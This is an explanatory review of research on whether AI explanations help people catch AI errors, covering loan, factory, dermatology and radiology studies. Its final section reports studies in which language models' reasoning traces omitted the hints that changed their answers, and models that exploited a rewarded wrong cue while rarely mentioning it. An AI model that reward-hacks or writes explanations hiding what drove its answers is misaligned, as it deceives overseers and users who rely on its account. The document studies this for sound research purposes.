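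People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but better than people given the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants). If one standard deviation were ten percentage points, advice with explanations would add about five points over no help, and adding explanations to advice would add just under one.

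Even that small gain is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or dropping participants after the fact. In low-risk studies, explanations added 0.05 to the effect of the advice, which is not statistically significant. They added 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average gain is 0.07 and no longer significant. In the comparison with no help at all, the low-risk studies instead reported the larger effect (0.62, against 0.37 in those with some concerns). So there is fairly solid evidence that AI advice helps people, but not that explanations add to that benefit.

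Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The estimated effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The 95 percent confidence interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

An average near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, reviewed only nine articles and found an insignificant average gain of 0.07 over advice alone. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Results in Haag's larger collection vary less than that range suggests. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the average hardly changed and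 most of the disagreement between studies disappeared. A designer should therefore expect a small effect, although a few settings seem to be different.

Both meta-analyses measured only accuracy. The officer's rise from 74 to 81 percent would count as a clear success, and the results would not show that he now misses half the errors he used to catch.

### What trust scores leave out

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable AI systems are and how much people trust them. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The paper calls this relationship moderate in its abstract and weak in its analysis, and "weak" is correct by the scale it cites.

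Even a much stronger correlation would not be evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because neither quantity measures whether the AI was right. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires. A typical questionnaire produces one score per person for the whole system, but to catch errors, people must treat some of the system's answers differently from others.

Suppose a bank adds explanations and two of its officers both raise their trust score from 4 to 5 out of 7. One is the officer in the table, who now catches 5 of 20 errors. The other uses the explanations to decide which answers to check. She accepts 76 right answers and only 5 wrong ones, so she catches 15 errors, and she trusts the system more because she can tell when it fails. A study of trust would record the same result for both officers, though she catches three times as many errors.

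### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In all eight they list, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51 percent accurate on their own and 75 percent accurate with AI advice and explanations, but the AI alone was 87 percent accurate. As the formula above shows, when the AI is more accurate than the person using it, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise accuracy.

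The researchers therefore set up a fairer test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. One task used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 book reviews. In the third, participants answered 20 questions from a US law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 65 percent of the time. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

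Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence, and others saw these plus an explanation. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that LIME identified as counting most toward the AI's answer, or toward each of the two possible answers. No tool could produce sensible explanations for the law-school questions, so one of the researchers used a test-preparation book to write a short argument for each option.

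In every task, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve people's performance. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI alone scored 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 percent, and people who also saw the words that led to its answer scored 88 percent.

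When the researchers separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, they found much the same pattern as in the officer's table. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Better explanations didn't change this. In the beer task, 70 percent of participants who saw phrases highlighted by one of the researchers called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

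The team also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy still didn't rise significantly. A likely reason is that the 25 reviews on which the AI was least confident included seven of its eight errors but also 18 correct answers. A reader who distrusted the AI on all 25 would lose more correct answers than she gained, unless she could tell which seven were wrong.

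The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw the words behind its answer highlighted were about 5 percent more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that people working alone rarely made. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that a few obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less. In the book task, 30 percent said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 percent in the law-school task. If so, the feedback and the obvious mistakes explain the improvement more than the highlighting does.

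### Showing people the formula

The highlighted words might have misdescribed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by showing some participants the actual formula a model used to predict apartment prices. Those participants followed the model no more closely than people who didn't see the formula, and they were sometimes worse at correcting its errors.

The researchers also had a group with no model, which shows how much harm the advice did by itself. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than this group. But the model priced one real apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, much too high. On that apartment, people with the model did worse than people without it, and those who could see the formula did worst.

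In the third experiment, participants first priced all twelve apartments by themselves. Only then did they see the model and revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far the advice moved each person:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone guesses $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, the weight they gave the model's estimate is 0.5. The weight was about the same whether people saw the simple formula or only the predictions of the eight-feature model. This time, seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors. They had already looked at each apartment without the distraction of coefficients, and they could see their own first estimate when they made their final one.

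In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the simple formula a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the eight-feature black box. But their estimates were just as far from the formula's predictions as from the black box's. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

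*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success, from a test of heat maps with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. Everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score between 0 and 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map that marked where the AI had detected a possible defect.

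The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards a worker passed and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. Balanced accuracy was 88.6 percent with the score alone and 96.3 percent with the heat map. The median error rate with the heat map was a fifth of the rate with the score alone. Workers with heat maps took no longer, at about five seconds per board.

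Workers with heat maps relied on the AI more appropriately. They accepted 98.6 percent of its right answers, compared with 93.5 percent for workers without heat maps, and overruled 96.9 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4 percent.

But nearly all of the gain came from workers accepting the AI's correct answers more often. The AI's scores on the task imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The heat maps therefore led the average worker to reject about ten fewer correct answers, but to accept only about 0.5 fewer wrong ones. The figure of 96.9 percent is based on just those five boards. Workers who had only the score also did worse than the AI, which reached 95.6 percent by itself, so they had a lot to gain from following its advice.

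Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, and the researchers present the two experiments as consistent. But heat maps had opposite effects in the two experiments on how often people caught the AI's errors. Radiologists with heat maps accepted more of the AI's right answers (82.1 percent, against 72.4 percent without them) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8 percent, against 57.7 percent).

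The pattern is the same as in the officer's table, but milder. Rejections of right answers fell by about a third and rejections of wrong answers by about an eighth, so the radiologists had not simply become more willing to accept the AI's answers. Both groups identified 90.4 percent of the X-rays with lesions, so they did not miss more disease either. The AI was again wrong about only five images, so the fall in rejections of wrong answers may be due to chance. Still, this experiment provides no evidence that the tool helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

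### Overriding the AI without better aim

An explanation can also make people reject advice more often without making them better at choosing what to reject. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which an AI predicted from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants read the biographies and decided whether to override the AI. The explanations showed keywords behind its prediction, some relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others to gender, such as "he" or "she".

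Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. De-Arteaga adds that the explanations did not make decisions fairer either.

The participants' suspicion was reasonable, but it did little to help them judge individual cases. Suppose the AI labels 100 women as teachers, partly because they are women, and 75 of them are teachers. Someone who overrides ten of these answers only because the explanation highlights "she" will be wrong about seven or eight of them on average. To do better, that person needs evidence about each woman, which only the rest of her biography can provide.

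### What separates the successes

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews this kind of experiment. In one set of studies, people made better decisions with explanations than they did unaided or with AI advice alone, though it is unclear whether the explanations improved their judgement or led them to follow the AI blindly. Many other studies found that explanations did not lead to appropriate reliance on the AI, or made reliance worse. In a few studies, people and the AI together did better than either alone.

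Expertise doesn't seem to explain the difference. Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help because experts can compare them with what they know. But on the circuit-board task, heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for people recruited online, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. The radiologists gained less, although they were experts. Both experiments used heat maps, so the format doesn't explain the difference either.

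The paper's title names a better explanation, verifiability. A factory worker who sees a red patch on the heat map can compare that spot with the same spot on the picture of the faultless board. If the two match, she knows within seconds that the AI has raised a false alarm. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without a lesion. When the map highlights a faint shadow, he knows that the AI flagged it as suspicious, but he still has to decide what it is.

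The other experiments fit this account reasonably well. Highlighted words show why a review might be positive, but a reader has to read the rest to learn whether it ends negatively. Checking an argument for a law-school answer takes about as much work as answering the question. Among people who said they used the explanations, 17 percent of those in the review tasks used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2 percent in the law-school task. People could have used the apartment formula to find the error, but only if they noticed the unusual number of bathrooms and asked how it affected the price.

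Even in the factory, a heat map makes only some of the AI's mistakes easy to check. A false alarm is easy to check because the map shows the worker where to look. If the AI misses a defect, the map may be blank there, and the worker has to search the board without its help.

The factory result also may not be evidence that explanations help. The score indicated that something might be wrong with a board, and the heat map showed where. The map was therefore more detailed advice, and a message such as "check the top left corner" might have worked equally well. To help workers, the map needs to point to the defect, and it hardly matters whether it describes how the AI computed the score. An unfaithful map that located the defects would be more useful to them than a faithful one that highlighted irrelevant parts of the board, although an engineer would want the faithful one.

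The loan officer has no reference comparable to the picture of a faultless board. If the explanation lists high debt as the main factor, he can compare the figure with the applicant's bank statements, which could reveal a mistake in her file, such as a loan that she has already repaid. But he can't use this comparison to check the model's prediction that someone with that much debt will default. He also gets no feedback after each case from which to learn when to doubt the model.

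A bank could measure how explanations affect a loan officer's decisions. It could mix old applications with known outcomes into the officer's work, show explanations for a random half of them, and compare how often the officer accepts right and wrong AI advice with and without an explanation. The results would cover only part of the officer's job, because the test can't include applications the bank refused, where it doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid.

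## Do clinicians and the public respond differently to the same explanation?

A doctor can check an AI's explanation against years of training, but a patient who photographs a mole at home usually can't. The doctor should therefore gain more from explanations if they help people judge advice, while the patient should be easier to mislead if explanations mainly persuade.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), where Xu works.

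### Moles and rashes

Each lay participant had a short lesson on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. The physicians had the harder task of diagnosing rashes and other conditions from 12 photographs. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. The AI diagnosed roughly 80 percent of these photographs correctly.

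Participants saw the AI's advice in one of four formats:

- the diagnosis and the AI's percentage confidence, with no explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map of the areas that counted towards the diagnosis
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images

A separate network made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's answer and asked it to explain the diagnosis. Whenever the network was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong answer. GPT-4V had no access to the network's computation, so its explanations could be plausible but would be faithful to that computation only by chance. In one case the network classified an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues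 found that the explanations rarely invented signs of disease and more often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

### The public

AI advice raised lay people's average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The effect depended on the format and on whether the AI was right. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
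| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimate that wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more when it included GPT-4V's reasons than when it gave only the diagnosis (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The reasons' overall advantage of about 3 points could be due to chance.

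That overall advantage also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare diagnosis, GPT-4V's reasons raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a worse AI, the two effects would cancel out when the AI was right about 58 percent of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83 percent of the time, so over 1,000 photographs its reasons would prevent about 40 mistakes and cause about 11. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which mistakes they are, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to a visit to the doctor.

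AI advice of any kind raised people's accuracy on harmless moles (nevi) by 11 points, but on melanomas by only half a point, which is not significant. An app with these effects would spare many people needless worry but would not make them better at recognising cancer.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, GPT-4V's reasons raised lay people's accuracy about 12 points more than poor heat maps and about 9 points more than poorly matched photographs. Lay people evidently found it hard to tell good reasons from bad ones. When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V's reasons weakened the link between how confident people were and how often they were right.

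The instructions to GPT-4V may have made its reasons especially persuasive. It was instructed to be brief, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else, which left little room to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the explanations sound more confident. A system that listed the missing signs might mislead fewer people, but the experiment did not include one.

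### The physicians

Without help, the physicians put the right condition first in 11.5 percent of cases. Seeing the diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 points, while seeing it with GPT-4V's reasons raised it by 17.7. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the 8.1-point difference is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with GPT-4V's reasons to 4.4 points better.

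When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient to the AI's mistakes. That may be so, but the physicians' accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall. If a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema and then switches to a different wrong diagnosis suggested by the AI, she has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. The lay task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer had been right before, and their score fell.

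The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. With its help they put the right diagnosis first in about 33 percent of cases, though the AI was right in about 80 percent. They included the right diagnosis among their three answers in about 60 percent, so many probably listed the AI's suggestion below their own. The AI was much better than the physicians at judging rashes in this experiment, so appropriate reliance would have meant following it more often. Their caution would be sensible if the physician were the better judge.

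Physicians' confidence rose significantly with heat maps and with GPT-4V's reasons, by about 3 points each, but not with the bare diagnosis. The reasons raised confidence even though they improved accuracy less than any other format. With the reasons, though, more confident physicians were also more often right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, but judging by its p-value, the 0.49 comes from only about 26 physicians.

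### Medical students on the same cases

The public and the physicians saw different photographs and answered different questions. GPT-4V was also told to write for a lay person in one experiment and for a medical expert in the other. To separate the effects of expertise and task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

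This is better evidence that training matters, but part of it rests on a doubtful measure. The researchers call participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. By this measure, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a physician can count as deferential without following any advice. Suppose she ignores the AI and is right 11.5 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong about two cases, and they are as hard as the rest, she has a 78 percent chance (0.885²) of missing both. Students may be classed as deferential more often partly because they know less dermatology.

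Xu attributes the difference to experts comparing an AI's reasons with what they already know. For a less experienced user, he told Columbia DBMI, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them." This fits the lay results well but the physicians' results less well, because the diagnosis the physicians had in mind before seeing the AI's was usually wrong.

The timing of the advice may matter too. In half of the experimental conditions, people answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis. In the other half, they saw the diagnosis with the photograph, then could reconsider after the diagnosis was hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Seeing the diagnosis first raised the share of "deferential" lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with GPT-4V's reasons. But there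 were only about 19 physicians in each condition (153 across eight), so the rise amounts to roughly four people. This is weak support for making people commit to a judgement before they see advice.

### How often experts follow wrong advice

A more direct way to test experts is to count how often their answers match the AI's when the AI is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did this with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 as a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

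Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped the radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on how often the radiologists agreed with the AI do not support this very well. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

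| What the radiologists saw | AI's first answer was right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The radiologists did better with the step-by-step explanation than with the brief answer because they accepted more of the right advice, and because GPT-4 gave more right diagnoses when it had to explain its steps. They followed wrong advice about as often with either format. Among cases where all three versions of the advice were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step explanation had no significant advantage. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference, and the step-by-step explanation still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness.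 The format may therefore help in itself, but probably by less than the headline figure.

The list of five diagnoses did worst. Doctors use such lists, called differential diagnoses, to avoid settling on one answer too early, but the radiologists here chose the AI's first suggestion in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses. However, the groups saw different mistakes, since GPT-4 was wrong about seven cases when it wrote lists and four when it explained its steps. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without any advice.

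When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation contained errors, the radiologists still gave the same diagnosis 94 percent of the time. They may have recognised the answer themselves and ignored the explanation, which is a good use of expertise. But their agreement with the diagnosis is therefore not evidence that the explanation was sound.

Expertise seems to protect people best from AI mistakes that they would not make themselves. In Xu's experiments, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when a photograph had unusual features that misled the AI. A doctor who recognises such a feature can reject the AI's answer whatever its explanation looks like. If the case is as hard for her as for the AI, she has less to check the explanation against.

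*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers reduced their overreliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation tool can't account for the result. The paper also describes an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

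### Ten people, ten responses

Experts with similar jobs can respond to an explanation in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor in the UK to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans, much as a clinician might recall a 30-week fetus from a previous scan.

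The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the statistical test treated the stages as if different people had completed them, which usually makes a small change harder to detect. Even if the second improvement was real, it might be due to practice, because the explanations always came last. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

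Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without. One went from agreeing with 49 percent of the AI's estimates to agreeing with 98 percent, and another went from 97 percent to 69 percent. Two agreed with every estimate in both stages, so the explanations could hardly have helped them find mistakes. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants did seem to know afterwards whether they had benefited, since those who called the explanations helpful tended to have improved their estimates.

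Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to increase trust, and that trust to increase reliance, but neither changed significantly. The average score for "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and one participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but by the end of the study they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool at work than at the start.

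Specialists in skin cancer varied too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 percent with AI advice alone to 82.7 percent. The gain was significant, so explanations can help even specialists. But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. A hospital that introduced the tool because of the average gain would need to find out which of its doctors did worse with it.

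### Trust without a test

Explanations usually increase doctors' trust. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports the same result for dermatologists.

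Only six studies tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86 percent of the AI's predictions, and deliberately misclassified cases did not deter them. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. The two positive studies had only 10 and 16 participants, and both used formats designed to make clinicians compare alternatives.

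Almost two-thirds of the studies in the review had ten clinicians or fewer, and about 60 percent had a high risk of bias. Counting positive results also gives a study of one clinician the same weight as a study of a hundred.

The review favours explanations based on examples, such as similar cases and counterfactual images, over heat maps. Its strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people, who preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map and trusted them more. But those people were not medical experts, so the result shows only what appeals to the public. In Xu's study, a wrong diagnosis lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 17.0 points when similar photographs accompanied it, so there is no sign that the examples protected them.

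Layout alone can change how much doctors trust an AI. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 general practitioners an AI's reasoning about lung disease as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the highlighted text most, but the layout made no significant difference to their accuracy. Even with the less reliable version of the AI, they chose the right diagnosis from three options more than 95 percent of the time, so no layout could have helped much.

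### In the clinic

Most of these tasks leave out much of what clinicians normally use. Xu's physicians could not ask about a tick bite, look at the rest of the patient's skin or order a test, which may be one reason their unaided accuracy was so low. Nicolson's sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Experts who lack their usual evidence may rely on an AI more than they would at work or be worse at spotting its mistakes.

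Few researchers have tested explanations on real patients. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. The reviewers found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to doubt the AI, and almost none that measured what happened to the patients.

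## Can a language model's account of its own answer be trusted?

In the skin-diagnosis study, GPT-4V explained the answers of a separate network that it could not examine. A language model's explanation of its own answer can still be unfaithful, even though the same network produces both. The model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely next words, and a likely explanation of a loan refusal can leave out whatever caused the refusal.

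Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and recommend decisions. The loan officer might see any of three texts about a recommendation:

- The reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before its recommendation. It can run to thousands of words, with false starts and corrections. The model takes in its own trace as it goes, so the trace can influence the recommendation.
- A summary condenses the trace, and another model may write it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary and keep back the trace itself.
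- A justification comes afterwards, for instance when the officer asks why the model recommended a refusal. It can't have influenced the recommendation, which the model had already made.

If the applicant's postcode changed the decision, it may not appear in the trace. Even if it does, the summary may leave it out as a detail. The justification may instead give a more plausible reason, "short credit history".

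### The hint test

Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a model's answers, so researchers plant a reason and see whether the trace mentions it.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a cue that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours option B.
3. If the answer changes to B, the cue probably caused the change.
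4. They check whether the trace mentions the cue.

Suppose the cue changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and 50 of those 200 traces mention it. The faithfulness score is 50/200, or 25 percent. The score excludes the other 800 answers because a trace can be faithful without mentioning a cue that made no difference. Models' answers also vary between runs without any cue, so researchers must estimate how many of the 200 changes would have happened anyway. If 20 would have, and none of those 20 traces mentions the cue, the score rises to 50/180, or 28 percent.

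Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, they put solved examples before the question, with the options in each example ordered so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that systematically left out the pattern. Some cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of reasoning task.

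Those models wrote out steps only because the prompt asked them to. AI companies have since trained models to write long traces before they answer, and researchers hoped these traces would be more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a trace is complete.

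The Anthropic team also trained models on tasks where a planted cue pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned the cue in fewer than 2 percent of their traces. An engineer checking the traces for this fault would almost certainly have missed it.

Traces may be least reliable when a model is given a hint, because it can follow the hint without writing down any steps. If a model needs intermediate results to finish a long calculation, the trace has to contain them in some form, so traces may describe hard calculations better than they describe what determined a close decision. A loan recommendation is more often a close decision than a calculation. Even traces of calculations call for caution, because Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which traces led to correct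 answers without any meaning a reader could follow.

The hint test also covers only cues that someone thinks to plant. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) instead examines factors already in the task. It compares the three factors that a model cites as most important with measurements of necessity and sufficiency. A factor is necessary to the extent that the output depends on its presence, and sufficient to the extent that it can produce the output by itself.

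Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gave partly correct accounts of their own answers. When the models recommended advisers, the factors they cited most often were close to those with the most measured influence. When they monitored prompts for risks, the risk they cited most often was not the strongest by either measure. A model can also rank the three factors it cites correctly but leave out a stronger one. For example, it might correctly rank debt above income and income above a missed payment, but omit the postcode, which had more influence than any of them.

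Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem, because models can cite similar factors in a similar order even when those factors don't match the measured influences on their answers. *Necessary or Sufficient?* recommends treating an explanation as a set of claims to test. The bank's engineers can run such tests, but the loan officer usually can't.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

An unfaithful account could still help someone decide whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates, recruited online and divided into five groups. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct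 judgement.

One group saw only the answers. Others also saw R1's trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
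|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and post-hoc explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". The table doesn't support this for traces, since people who saw them accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. With one-sided arguments, people's acceptance rose by 14 percentage points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the 4-point rise is about four judgements.

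The paper's own measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for one-sided arguments and 41.9 percent for traces. Yet Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They attribute the high rate in the answer-only group to people with limited knowledge being unable to judge a bare answer, which would mean that the explanations helped those people.

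The significance tests compare every group with the one that saw arguments for and against. None directly compares traces or one-sided arguments with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the abstract's claim. For wrong answers, the only significant difference was that people were more likely to accept them with a one-sided argument than with arguments on both sides (the odds were 1.73 times as high, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). The fall from 54.2 percent with the answer alone to 46.9 percent with both sides could be due to chance (p = 0.156).

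People who saw arguments for both sides made significantly more correct judgements overall than people who saw only the answer, in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and problems. In a simpler comparison, the gain was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. So there is reasonable evidence that arguing both sides misleads people less than arguing one, and weak evidence that it is better than showing no explanation.

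Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had no part in producing the answers. The figure was 56.5 percent for traces, the only texts in the experiment that R1 wrote while working out an answer. Asking users whether an explanation helped them understand the AI therefore measures how plausible the explanation is.

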